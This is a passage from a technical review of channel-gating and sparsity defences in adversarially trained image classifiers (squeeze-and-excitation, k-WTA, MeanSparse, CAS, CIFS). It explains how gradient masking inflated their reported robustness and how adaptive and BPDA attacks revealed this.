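Peng and colleagues combined the squeeze-and-excitation block, with r = 4, with three other changes. They made the networks deeper and narrower, shrank the image more gradually in the first layers, and replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that also acts as a gate because it multiplies each feature by its own sigmoid. They mark the resulting networks with the prefix "Ra", for robust architecture, so the WideResNet version is RaWideResNet.

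The researchers added the changes to a ResNet-50 one at a time on ImageNet. Accuracy under 10-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255 rose by 3.28 percentage points with the new depth and width, 1.03 with the changes to the first layers, 1.53 with squeeze-and-excitation and 3.22 with SiLU. Squeeze-and-excitation therefore accounted for about a sixth of the total gain of 9.06 points. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.22 points, so the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack rose only from 60.2% to 60.5%.

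With full adversarial training, the complete design raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 34.96% to 44.14%. A RaWideResNet-101-2 reached 48.94%, while the ordinary version reached 42.00% with more parameters. The advantage was smaller for the best CIFAR-10 models. With 50 million synthetic training images, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 70.69% and its Ra version 71.07%. The MeanSparse network with the record AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 builds on this design.

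### Attention without adversarial training

In *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2021), Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with and without CBAM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They report no adversarial training for any model. They used FGSM with budgets up to 0.3 and PGD with a budget of 0.2 (51/255), which is more than six times the usual limit. They also ran transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on one network and apply it to another.

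On CIFAR-10, the plain network kept 13.57% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.05, while the network with CBAM kept 0.37%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 42.42% and 17.59%. PGD reduced both networks to zero accuracy on both datasets within ten steps. But on CIFAR-100, the network with CBAM kept 12.6% accuracy after five steps of PGD and 2.84% after twenty, while the plain network kept only 0.17% after five. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention may help when there are many classes.

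Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for the CIFAR-100 result, because the CBAM network shows two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. At a budget of 0.2, a single step of FGSM reduced its accuracy to 1.39%, lower than the 2.84% after twenty steps of PGD. At a budget of 0.05, FGSM perturbations computed on VGG-16 reduced its accuracy more (to 15.74%) than perturbations computed from its own gradients (to 19.29%). The plain ResNet-50 shows neither sign on CIFAR-100. The study therefore gives little evidence that attention blocks make a network robust without adversarial training.

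### Corrupted images and current use

The evidence on robustness so far concerns adversarial attacks. The comparisons by Huang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues do not cover corrupted test sets such as ImageNet-C, so this line of work leaves open how these blocks affect robustness to noise, blur or fog.

The squeeze step averages each channel over its feature map. On a 56 × 56 map, random errors that are independent and average to zero shrink by a factor of 56 in the channel's average, so they should hardly change the gates. Fog or a change in contrast shifts many features in the same direction, and averaging does not remove such a shift. Channel gates should therefore be more robust to fine-grained noise than to fog, although noise that has passed through a ReLU no longer averages to zero, which weakens this prediction.

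Recent work on adversarial training often uses squeeze-and-excitation blocks without examining their effect. *SORA* (2026) proposes a faster way to generate attacks during training, and one of its test networks is SENet-18, a ResNet-18 with these blocks. It does not address whether the gates themselves help.

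## Gates that keep or block activations by size: k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse

The squeeze-and-excitation block computes smooth multipliers with a small trained network. A simpler kind of gate has no weights of its own and either passes a feature on or blocks it, depending on how the feature compares with others in its layer or with a fixed threshold. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defence keeps only the largest features of each layer, and its inventors trained networks with it from the start. MeanSparse removes small deviations of a feature from its average, and its inventors added it to networks that had already gone through adversarial training.

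Both k-WTA and MeanSparse were reported to raise a network's robust accuracy, but in each case a stronger attack eliminated the gain. Under these attacks, the accuracy of the k-WTA networks fell to almost zero, while that of the MeanSparse networks stayed close to its level without the gate.

### Keeping the k largest features

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced every ReLU in a network with the function

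φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest features of the layer, and 0 otherwise

Like ReLU, k-winners-take-all multiplies each feature by one or zero. With ReLU the choice depends only on the feature's own sign, but here it depends on the feature's size relative to all the others, so a feature can be set to zero because another one grew.

For a layer with N features and a sparsity ratio γ, k is γ · N, rounded down. In a convolutional network, the layer keeps the k largest activations across all channels and positions together. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 features has 65,536 features, so at γ = 0.1 it keeps 6,553.

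Xiao and colleagues wanted to make the gradient useless to an attacker. They aimed for a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", which is close to a definition of gradient masking. They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences of this kind, but argued that theirs was different. BPDA needs a smooth approximation of the step that disrupts the gradient, and they knew of none for k-WTA. Even if one existed, they argued, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the approximation errors would accumulate.

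### How a tiny change swaps the winners

Take a layer with three features that depend on a single input value x:

y₁ = 2, y₂ = 1.25 + 0.5x, y₃ = 1 + x

Suppose k = 2 and the next layer computes the score s = y₁ + 3y₂ − 3y₃ from the activations the gate keeps. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "truck".

At x = 0.49, the features are 2, 1.495 and 1.49. The gate keeps the first two, and the score is 2 + 3 × 1.495 = 6.485, so the classifier confidently predicts cat. At x = 0.51, the features are 2, 1.505 and 1.51. Since y₃ is now larger than y₂, the gate keeps y₃ instead, and the score is 2 − 3 × 1.51 = −2.53, so the classifier predicts truck. The input changed by 0.02, less than the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

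The gradient does not show this. At x = 0.49, y₂ is the only surviving feature that changes with x, so the slope of the score is 3 × 0.5 = +1.5. An attacker using the gradient to lower the score would therefore reduce x, which is the wrong direction.

ReLU keeps all three features because they are all positive. The score falls from 2.015 at x = 0.49 to 1.985 at x = 0.51, with a slope of −1.5 throughout. The gradient correctly gives this change, and the class stays the same. In this example, the k-WTA gate therefore creates the adversarial example, and its gradient does not reveal it.

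### Why such a network can still learn

Xiao and colleagues proved that these jumps are dense. If a single layer with random weights is wide enough, its set of winners almost certainly changes once the input has moved a given distance sideways. Moving the input straight outward only rescales it, which leaves the ranking unchanged if there are no bias terms. The required width grows roughly with the inverse square of the sideways distance.

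The function can be trained despite its many jumps, because training changes the weights rather than the image, and Xiao and colleagues found that the loss varied fairly smoothly with the weights. They attribute this to the width of the layer. In a very wide layer, different training images have nearly separate sets of winners, so an update for one image leaves most others undisturbed, and the few jumps that do occur average out over the training set.

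Training converged slowly when the ratio γ was 0.2 or less, so for values below 0.2 the researchers started with a larger ratio and lowered it in small steps, training for two more passes through the data after each step. Robust accuracy, as they measured it, peaked at around γ = 0.1. A lower ratio makes each jump larger but jumps rarer, and below 0.1 clean accuracy also dropped sharply.

### The reported gains

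The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Without adversarial training, the k-WTA network at γ = 0.1 kept 13.1% accuracy under the most successful attack Xiao and colleagues tried, and the ReLU network kept 0.0%. With adversarial training, k-WTA kept 50.7% and ReLU 43.6%, but clean accuracy was lower with k-WTA, at 78.9% compared with 83.5%. (Tramèr and colleagues, who tested the claim for k-WTA, give it as 50.0%.) On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adversarially trained k-WTA kept 56.9% and ReLU 42.7%.

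Xiao and colleagues looked for a common symptom of gradient masking, an attack without access to the network that outperforms one with access, and did not find it. But the only attacks without access that they ran were transfer attacks, including one that computed its perturbations on an independently trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two such copies can differ greatly internally, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The weak results of these attacks therefore do not rule out gradient masking. The attacks with access also took only 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point.

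In the published results, the C&W attack probably failed to search properly on the k-WTA network. On the adversarially trained ReLU network, C&W was slightly more effective than PGD, leaving 43.6% accuracy compared with 46.3%. On the k-WTA network it was much less effective, leaving 64.4% compared with 51.4%. The C&W attack used here minimises a different measure of perturbation size from the one in the budget, so some gap between the two attacks would not be surprising, but it is surprising that their order reversed when only the activation function changed.

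### How the adaptive attack worked

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps on the released code. The loss rose and fell without a steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the score margin around a clean image. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the margin alternated between almost constant plateaus and sudden jumps. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the next.

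Their attack therefore replaced the gradient at the image with an average over its surroundings:

g(x) = average of ∇L(x + δ, y) over many random δ

They drew 20,000 random shifts for each step, in pairs of opposite sign, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, the network without adversarial training had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 0.16%.

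The toy example shows how averaging the slope over random shifts can help the attacker. Around x = 0.49, about 63% of the shifts land where y₂ wins and the slope is +1.5, and the other 37% land beyond the swap, where the slope is −3. The average slope is about −0.19, so the attacker now moves x upward, towards the jump.

In a real network, each plateau's gradient depends partly on which features win there. That part varies between plateaus and tends to cancel in the average, leaving the trend that the plateaus share because the network has to recognise cats and trucks on all of them. If the varying parts were independent, averaging 20,000 gradients would shrink them by a factor of about 141. A shared trend that started one-twentieth as strong as the varying parts would then be about seven times stronger than the remaining noise.

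This takes two million gradient computations per image, but as Athalye and colleagues put it, a defence does not become more robust just by making adversarial examples slower to compute.

Attacks that use far fewer gradients also work. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained k-WTA network of a different design, a DenseNet-121, with 79.28% clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 18.50%, and one run of AutoAttack's version of PGD combined with 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack reduces it to 7.40%. The attacks did not need a smooth substitute for the k-WTA activation, which Xiao and colleagues had thought impossible. Tramèr and colleagues leave finding one as an exercise for their readers.

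### Why the gate made adversarial training worse

The adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in the original experiments. A better attack might lower that number somewhat, but no known attack at this budget reduces the accuracy of such networks to zero. The k-WTA network's accuracy did fall to zero, despite the same training, so adding the gate removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

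This probably happened because the gate weakened the attack used during training, which is how Tramèr and colleagues explain such failures in general. On a jagged loss surface, PGD finds a perturbation that is closer to arbitrary than to the worst one. The network learns to classify the perturbed images correctly and its training loss falls, but training does not reveal the much worse perturbations nearby.

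Athalye and colleagues had documented the same effect two years earlier with thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones before it enters the network. Its inventors reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with an attack designed for the encoding. A BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone achieved in the same comparison.

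A weak training attack may not fully explain k-WTA's vulnerability. As the toy example shows, the jumps can themselves create adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues raised the same possibility for regions where an ordinary network would be correct and confident. Separating the two causes would require training a k-WTA network against the averaged attack. That attack uses 20,000 gradients per step, which is too many for ordinary training, but a smaller version with a few dozen shifts might be informative.

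### An earlier gate that relied on chance

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues published in 2018, also sets some of each layer's features to zero. It chooses them at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, so the same image keeps a different set of features on every pass. It then scales up the features it keeps to compensate, so unlike most gates in this literature, it amplifies features in the absolute sense.

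Dhillon and colleagues tested stochastic activation pruning only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. They also fixed a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger budget was below 10%.

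Random pruning makes the gradient vary between passes through the network, and an attacker can defeat it by averaging gradients over the random draws. k-WTA makes the gradient vary between nearby images, so the attacker averages over those images instead. This variation is easier to overlook than that from pruning, because a k-WTA network is deterministic and its gradients look ordinary at any single point.

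### What the MeanSparse operator does

The gate in *MeanSparse* (2024, revised in 2025) works on a feature's distance from its usual value. One pass over the training data gives each channel c a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. From then on, an operator placed after the activation function changes each feature a of that channel to

a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a′ = a otherwise

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.1, so the operator changes every value between 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves all other values unchanged.

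One can also write the operator as a gate on the deviation:

a′ = μ + g(a) · (a − μ), where g(a) is 0 within the threshold and 1 outside it

MeanSparse replaces activations close to a feature's mean with the mean itself. The idea is that small fluctuations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. If the mean is 0.8 and an attacker shifts the feature from 0.82 to 0.87, the next layer receives 0.8 both times.

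The formula comes from a sparsity penalty, which charges a fixed price for every feature that differs from its mean, no matter by how much. Let d = a − μ be a feature's deviation, and look for a replacement u that stays close to d but is preferably zero:

minimise ½(u − d)² + λ · 1[u ≠ 0]

Setting u to zero costs ½d². Any other choice costs at least λ, and u = d costs exactly that. Zero is therefore the cheaper option whenever ½d² ≤ λ, that is, whenever |d| ≤ √(2λ). Small deviations vanish and large ones pass unchanged, which is the operator above with √(2λ) as its threshold. (A penalty on the size of the deviation, instead of a fixed price, would have shrunk the large ones as well.)

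Writing the threshold as α · σ lets one value of α work for channels with very different scales. The designers search for a compromise value of α after training, because a larger α blocks more of the attacker's changes but also more of the picture. The finished networks lose very little accuracy on clean images. On RobustBench, for example, the operator lowers the clean accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 93.68% to 93.60%.

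### Why MeanSparse comes after training

The output is constant within the blocked zone, so if the operator were present during training, no gradient would flow back through a blocked feature to the weights that produce it. Because many features lie near their mean, much of the training signal would be lost. The mean and standard deviation would also shift with every update.

The experience with k-WTA also suggests that adversarial training through an operator that hides gradients would weaken the training attack. MeanSparse is added only after training, so the weights are trained against a full-strength attack.

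Because the gate is added after training, the same weights can be tested with and without it, which isolates its effect. The only remaining doubt is whether the attack used in the test is strong enough.

### Gains under AutoAttack, and what BPDA left of them

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, reported a record accuracy of 72.08% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, up from 71.07% for the same RaWideResNet without the operator. The revised version starts from stronger networks and reports the higher records already mentioned. On ImageNet, the record rose from 59.56% to 62.12%. The table below gives the CIFAR figures.

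*MeanSparse* acknowledges that the operator masks gradients to some extent, and its appendix reports two tests that address this. The first uses Square Attack, which is unaffected by masking because it needs no gradients. However, on adversarially trained networks, a random search like this usually finds fewer adversarial examples than a working gradient attack, so withstanding it is weak evidence for a gain of one or two points. The second is an adaptive attack, run only on a ResNet-18, which never brought accuracy below 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the network without the operator. The paper reports no test with BPDA, the standard method for attacking through a step that has no useful gradient.

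The BPDA results on RobustBench, which does not name who ran the attacks, come from both of AutoAttack's PGD variants.

| Network | Without operator, AutoAttack | With operator, AutoAttack | With operator, BPDA | Change from the network without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
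| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% | −0.42 |

The gain disappears in all three networks, including the RobustBench entry for CIFAR-100. It is less clear whether the operator does harm. The MeanSparse networks were tested with AutoAttack and an additional attack, and extra attempts nearly always find a few more adversarial examples, which could explain the losses of about half a point. The loss of 2.13 points in the RaWideResNet looks too large to be explained by the extra attack, so the operator probably made that network more vulnerable.

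Another ranking by Croce and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It orders CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy when an attacker may change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. A plain WideResNet-70-16 comes first with 84.97%, and a MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 comes second.

These tables don't include a BPDA result for the ImageNet record. BPDA lowered the accuracy of the three CIFAR networks by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar loss on ImageNet would lower 62.12% to between 59.0% and 59.9%, a range that includes the 59.56% the network achieves without the operator.

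### Why the operator protects so little

The abstract of *MeanSparse* states that reducing variations around the mean can "strongly attenuate the adversarial perturbations". This is true for a single feature in the middle of the blocked zone, but the operator can amplify a perturbation to a feature near the edge. In the channel with a mean of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1, an attacker who moves a feature from 0.89 to 0.91 changes the output from 0.80 to 0.91, so a shift of 0.02 becomes one of 0.11.

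These two effects nearly cancel. Suppose that a channel's features follow a bell curve and that an attacker moves all of them up by the same tiny amount. The share of this shift that gets through, on average, is

share = P(|a − μ| > ασ) + 2α · p(α)

where p is the height of the standard bell curve. The first term covers the features outside the zone, which pass the shift on unchanged. The second covers those that jump at its two edges. For α = 0.2, the sum is 0.841 + 0.156 = 0.998. The operator blocks about 16% of the features and still lets through 99.8% of the total shift.

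Real features do not follow a bell curve exactly, especially after a ReLU, so the true share will differ, but the principle is more general. The operator's output rises over the same range as its input, so flattening one stretch makes the rise at its edges steeper. The next layer adds up many features, so it responds mainly to their total.

A standard gradient attack misses this because the gradient reflects the flat stretches but not the jumps. With 16% of the features blocked in each layer, a path through ten operators would be fully open only about 18% of the time if the blocking were independent across layers. Skip connections bypass the operators, which may be why AutoAttack still works as well as it does.

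BPDA corrects the error by treating the operator, only when computing the gradient, as if it had a slope everywhere. The obvious way to do this is to treat the output as equal to the input, which is a very good approximation because the two never differ by more than α · σ. Xiao and colleagues' argument that errors would accumulate from layer to layer is therefore much weaker here than for k-WTA, which can set a feature of any size to zero.

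Attackers who need a stand-in still have to choose it well. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* addresses this problem in networks whose units output only one or zero. It notes that the gradients from stand-ins can also vanish, and proposes adjusting the stand-in's sharpness to the inputs during the attack. A better stand-in might also lower the MeanSparse figures a little further.

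### How far the two cases differ

K-winners-take-all and MeanSparse are both discontinuous, and both appeared more robust than they were because gradient attacks could not account for the jumps. The best known attacks lowered k-winners-take-all's robust accuracy from an apparent 50% to 0.16%, but MeanSparse's only from an apparent 75.28% to 73.10%.

Training accounts for most of this gap. The k-WTA networks had to learn robustness with the gate in place and failed to, while the MeanSparse networks were already robust when the gate was added. MeanSparse also makes smaller jumps. A feature that crosses the edge of its zone changes by α · σ, a fraction of its normal variation, and the other features in the layer stay the same. When one feature displaces another from the top k in a k-WTA layer, the displaced feature drops to zero and the new one jumps from zero to its full value, which can change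 the winners in every later layer.

MeanSparse's overestimated robustness is harder to detect than k-WTA's because the overestimate is smaller. AutoAttack reduced the k-WTA DenseNet's accuracy to 18.50%, which was already a poor result, and RobustBench flags that evaluation as potentially unreliable. It does not flag the evaluations of the MeanSparse networks, whose results under AutoAttack looked like normal progress. An overestimate of two points is small, but it is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

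The overestimate can also distort comparisons in other papers. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a MeanSparse version of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, as one of its ImageNet baselines. It describes an evaluation with AutoAttack's two PGD variants and Square Attack, using 40 steps instead of the usual 100. The paper estimates that this raises all reported accuracies by about half a percentage point and keeps comparisons between models fair. The comparisons are fair only if the weaker attack raises every model's measured accuracy equally. Any attack without BPDA gives a MeanSparse network an extra advantage, so an equally robust method will appear less robust.

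## Reweighting channels by their relevance to the predicted class: CAS and CIFS

K-winners-take-all and MeanSparse select features by size alone. Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) and channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), both from 2021, take into account which class each channel supports. Partway through the network, a small extra classifier predicts the image's class. Gates then amplify the channels that support this prediction relative to those that count against it.

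CAS and CIFS both reportedly achieve higher robust accuracy after adversarial training. However, an attacker may also be able to change the class prediction that controls the gates, causing them to amplify the wrong channels.

### Which channels an attack activates

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared how clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images activate the 512 channels just before the last layer of a ResNet-18. They averaged each channel over all positions and counted it as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest average. In a network without adversarial training, attacked images produced larger activations and spread them more evenly, often activating channels that clean images of the same class rarely activated. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in size, but attacked images still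 activated roughly 150 channels that clean images seldom used.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, sorted the channels by their effect on the class scores. The last layer of a ResNet-18 computes the score of class c as a weighted sum of the channel averages fⱼ:

s_c = Σⱼ w_{c,j} · fⱼ

A channel is positively relevant to a class if increasing its activation raises the class's score, and negatively relevant otherwise. In this layer, the sign of the channel's weight for that class determines which it is. In the adversarially trained network, about 150 negatively relevant channels were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

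The classes also differed widely in robustness. Under PGD-20, the network classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats. The most active channels tended to have the largest weights for automobiles, but not for cats. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed that suppressing negatively relevant channels and scaling the others according to their relevance makes a network more robust. In a later thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, Yan (2022) adds that attacks also under-activate the positively relevant channels.

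The formula for s_c implies that an attack can lower the true class's score only by raising channels with negative weights or lowering channels with positive ones. Nearly every successful attack will therefore produce this pattern, unless it works purely by raising another class's score. The pattern describes an attack's effect on the last layer, and we cannot tell from it whether suppressing those channels would make the attack harder.

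### How CAS computes its gates

CAS feeds the channel averages into an auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer with one weight M_{c,j} for each class and channel. The weights for one class then serve as the gates:

f′ⱼ = M_{y,j} · fⱼ in training

f′ⱼ = M_{ŷ,j} · fⱼ at test time

Here y is the true label and ŷ is the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts, which replaces y at test time because the true label is unknown. These gates have no fixed range, so a weight can exceed one, which amplifies the channel in the absolute sense, or be negative, which flips the channel's sign.

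The training loss adds the auxiliary classifiers' errors to the error of the final prediction:

L = L_final + (β / S) · Σₛ L_aux,s

where S is the number of CAS modules and β sets their weight. Bai and colleagues computed the training perturbations against this combined loss.

As a control, they also trained a ResNet-18 with the auxiliary classifier but without the multiplication. It kept 44.20% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.50% for ordinary adversarial training and 48.88% for full CAS. These results suggest that the gain came from the multiplication rather than the extra classifier, provided the attack worked equally well on all three networks. It may not have, because the multiplication itself could have weakened the attack.

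### Why the first guess decides the answer

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, with one channel each. Each class has a weight of 1 for its own channel and −0.5 for the other, in both the auxiliary classifier and the final layer. A picture of a cat activates the cat channel at 1.0 and the dog channel at 0.8.

The auxiliary scores are 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for cat and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for dog, so the guess is cat. Multiplying the two channels by the cat weights, 1 and −0.5, gives 1.0 and −0.4. The final scores are then 1.2 for cat and −0.9 for dog, which increases cat's lead from 0.3 to 2.1.

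If an attacker raises the dog channel from 0.8 to 1.1, the auxiliary scores become 0.45 for cat and 0.6 for dog, and the dog weights turn the channels into −0.5 and 1.1. The final scores are −1.05 for cat and 1.35 for dog, so the network is now wrong by a margin of 2.4. The gates greatly widen the margin of the auxiliary prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

The gradient of the final prediction misleads the attacker here. As long as the guess is cat, the final lead of cat over dog equals

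1.5 · f_cat + 0.75 · f_dog

Raising the dog channel increases this lead because the gate has flipped that channel's sign. An attacker who follows the gradient will therefore lower the dog channel, which makes the cat guess more secure. The choice of gates contributes nothing to the computed gradient, since it changes only when the guess does. The auxiliary classifier's lead is 1.5 · (f_cat − f_dog), so an attacker who follows its gradient will correctly raise the dog channel and lower the cat channel.

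The formula also suggests a problem with using the true label in training. With the cat gates, cat gets the highest score for any positive activations. The later layers can get the label from the gates, so training does little to teach them to recover from a wrong guess. Real networks have less tidy weights, but the results of the attacks on CAS closely match this account.

### Attacks on the auxiliary predictions

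Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose how much weight to put on the final prediction and how much on the auxiliary ones. They put CAS modules in the last two blocks of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ran PGD-100 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| What the attacker targets | Accuracy of the CAS network |
|---|---|
| nothing (clean images) | 86.73% |
| final prediction only | 88.24% |
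| final and auxiliary predictions, equally weighted | 56.02% |
| both auxiliary predictions | 46.55% |
| second auxiliary prediction only | 87.72% |
| first auxiliary prediction only | 43.22% |

Attacking the final prediction made the network slightly more accurate than it was on clean images, as expected from the toy example. Attacking the second module also failed, presumably because its input had already passed through the first module's gates. Only the attack on the first guess succeeded, bringing accuracy below the plain network's 44.72%.

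Bai and colleagues had considered this weakness. They attacked the combined loss in most of their tests and the module alone in a few, and in those few CAS still did better than ordinary adversarial training. But several of their results look suspicious in hindsight. With one newer attack, accuracy was 46.27% when the attack targeted the module alone and 49.56% when it targeted the combined loss, so including the final prediction hindered the attacker. Under an attack that only queries the network's outputs, CAS kept 83.32% accuracy and the plain network 45.05%. When they combined CAS with TRADES, accuracy was 65.21% after a single FGSM step and 67.17% after the iterative C&W attack. Higher accuracy under an iterative attack than under a single step is a warning sign of gradient masking, although the two attacks use different losses. Bai and colleagues attributed the high C&W figures to larger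 margins between the classes. The margins in the toy example also grew, but the attacker did not have to change the channels any more than before.

Attackers can exploit intermediate features even in networks without such modules. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) froze defended networks and trained small classifiers on their intermediate blocks. Each classifier applied one linear layer to the channel averages, as in CAS. The attack then followed the gradient of a weighted mix of one such classifier's output and the final prediction. The second-to-last residual block was usually the weakest. On each of twenty CIFAR-10 defences, the most computationally intensive version of the attack reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points more than AutoAttack did. Yu and colleagues did not test CAS or CIFS, but CAS would make part of the attack easier because it already includes a trained intermediate classifier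 and lets that classifier control the later layers.

*LAFEAT* also tests the auxiliary losses without reweighting. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained two WideResNet-32-10 networks, one with extra classifiers on its blocks. The extra classifiers raised clean accuracy from 79.56% to 83.53%, but accuracy under the full attack only from 41.05% to 41.26%. Together with the control by Bai and colleagues, this makes it unlikely that auxiliary training alone gives much protection.

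### The three steps of CIFS

CIFS also uses an early guess of the class, but more cautiously. First, a probe network computes class scores from the layer's features. Yan and colleagues used a linear probe in the network's last block and a two-layer probe in the block before it. They used probes rather than the network's real output because that output depends on the gates, so training would have had to differentiate through gradients of gradients, which they expected to be unstable.

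The second step measures each channel's relevance. It asks how much the sum of the probe's k highest scores would rise if every feature in the channel rose by the same small amount δⱼ:

gⱼ = ∂/∂δⱼ Σ (k highest scores of the probe), at δ = 0

In training, the true label replaces the highest-scoring class. For a linear probe on channel averages, gⱼ is the sum of channel j's weights for the k classes. With k = 1, this is the value CAS uses as its gate.

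The third step turns relevance into a multiplier that is never negative. Yan and colleagues tried three functions. The table shows each function's multipliers for relevances of 2 and −1, relative to its multiplier for a relevance of 1.

| Function | Multiplier mⱼ | Relevance 2 | Relevance −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, α = 10 | 1 / (1 + e^(−α·gⱼ)) | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| softplus, α = 5 | (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(α·gⱼ)) | 2.00 | 0.001 |
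| softmax, T = 1 | e^(gⱼ/T) / Σᵢ e^(gᵢ/T) | 2.72 | 0.14 |

The sigmoid removes negatively relevant channels and treats the others alike. Softplus and softmax also give larger weights to the more relevant of the remaining channels. Under PGD-20, the plain ResNet-18 kept 46.64% accuracy, and CIFS kept 49.87% with the sigmoid, 50.38% with softplus and 51.23% with softmax. On the cat class, softmax raised accuracy from 16.7% to 22.3%.

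Yan and colleagues conclude that suppressing negatively relevant channels helps and that ranking the rest helps further. The table makes this a little less clear. Softmax did best, but at a given relevance it suppresses a negatively relevant channel the least. The network can compensate by learning larger weights, and it did adapt to the gates. With softmax, most channels ended up with weights near zero and rarely became active, and the prediction depended on a few channels.

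### Why two guesses work better than one

When an attack changes a classifier's top prediction, the true class often ranks second. Under PGD-20, the top prediction of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was correct for 46.62% of images, but the true class was among the top two for 71.71%. If CIFS computes relevance from the top two classes, it will therefore usually amplify the channels relevant to the true class.

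In the toy example, adding the cat and dog weights gives each channel a relevance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both receive the same multiplier, so the choice between cat and dog depends on the later layers. The gates can still suppress channels that support a third class, such as truck.

The ablation supports this account. With k = 1, CIFS kept 47.24% accuracy under PGD-20, barely more than the plain network. An attack on the probe alone produced the same figure, so the final prediction failed whenever the probe did. With k = 2, an attack on the probe alone left the probe right on 48.72% of images and the final prediction right on 54.96%, so the later layers corrected the probe on about 6% of all images. The attacker then had to target both predictions, which lowered accuracy to 51.23%. With k = 3, accuracy was 49.91%, perhaps because a third class brings in too many irrelevant channels.

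Using two classes also seems to avoid the severe gradient masking of CAS. Under PGD-100, CIFS kept 49.94% accuracy when the attacker targeted only the final prediction and 48.70% under the strongest combination that Yan and colleagues tried. Against the same range of attacks, CAS kept 43.22%, and the plain network, which has no auxiliary predictions to attack, kept 44.72%. CIFS gained about four points over the plain network, but its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower and it took about 4% longer to train.

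### A gain that depends on when training stops

These figures come from the end of training, after 120 epochs (passes through the training data). Late in training, adversarially trained networks often lose accuracy on attacked test images while still improving on the training images. The usual remedy is to keep the network from its best epoch.

Most of the advantage disappears at the best epoch. The plain ResNet-18 had 49.47% accuracy under PGD-100, and CIFS had 49.76%. With a WideResNet-28-10, the plain network did better than CIFS, at 54.17% against 52.03%, but by the end of training it had fallen to 47.08% while CIFS still had 51.51%. CAS was less accurate than the plain ResNet-18 even at its best epoch, with 45.69%.

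On CIFAR-10, CIFS mainly prevented a late decline that early stopping can also prevent. Yan and colleagues suggest that removing redundant channels limits the network's capacity to overfit, which would explain both the stable late results and the larger network's lower peak. On SVHN, CIFS still gave a small gain at the best epoch (48.36% against 47.59%).

The benefit also depends on the training method. With friendly adversarial training, which uses milder perturbations at first, CIFS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-100 from 45.35% to 49.52%. With TRADES, it lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%. A loss of five points under a standard training method is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppressing negatively relevant channels makes networks robust in general.

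### AutoAttack and the 2026 re-run

The table lists the results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last three rows come from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), in which Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues retrained both methods to compare them with their own module.

| Study | Attack | Plain | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
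| Bai and colleagues | PGD-20, combined loss | 46.50% | 48.88% | – |
| | AutoAttack | 41.90% | 44.74% | – |
| Yan and colleagues | PGD-100, strongest target | 44.72% | 43.22% | 48.70% |
| | two parts of AutoAttack | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | PGD-20 | 49.12% | 50.02% | 51.30% |
| | PGD-100 | 47.51% | 48.93% | 49.45% |
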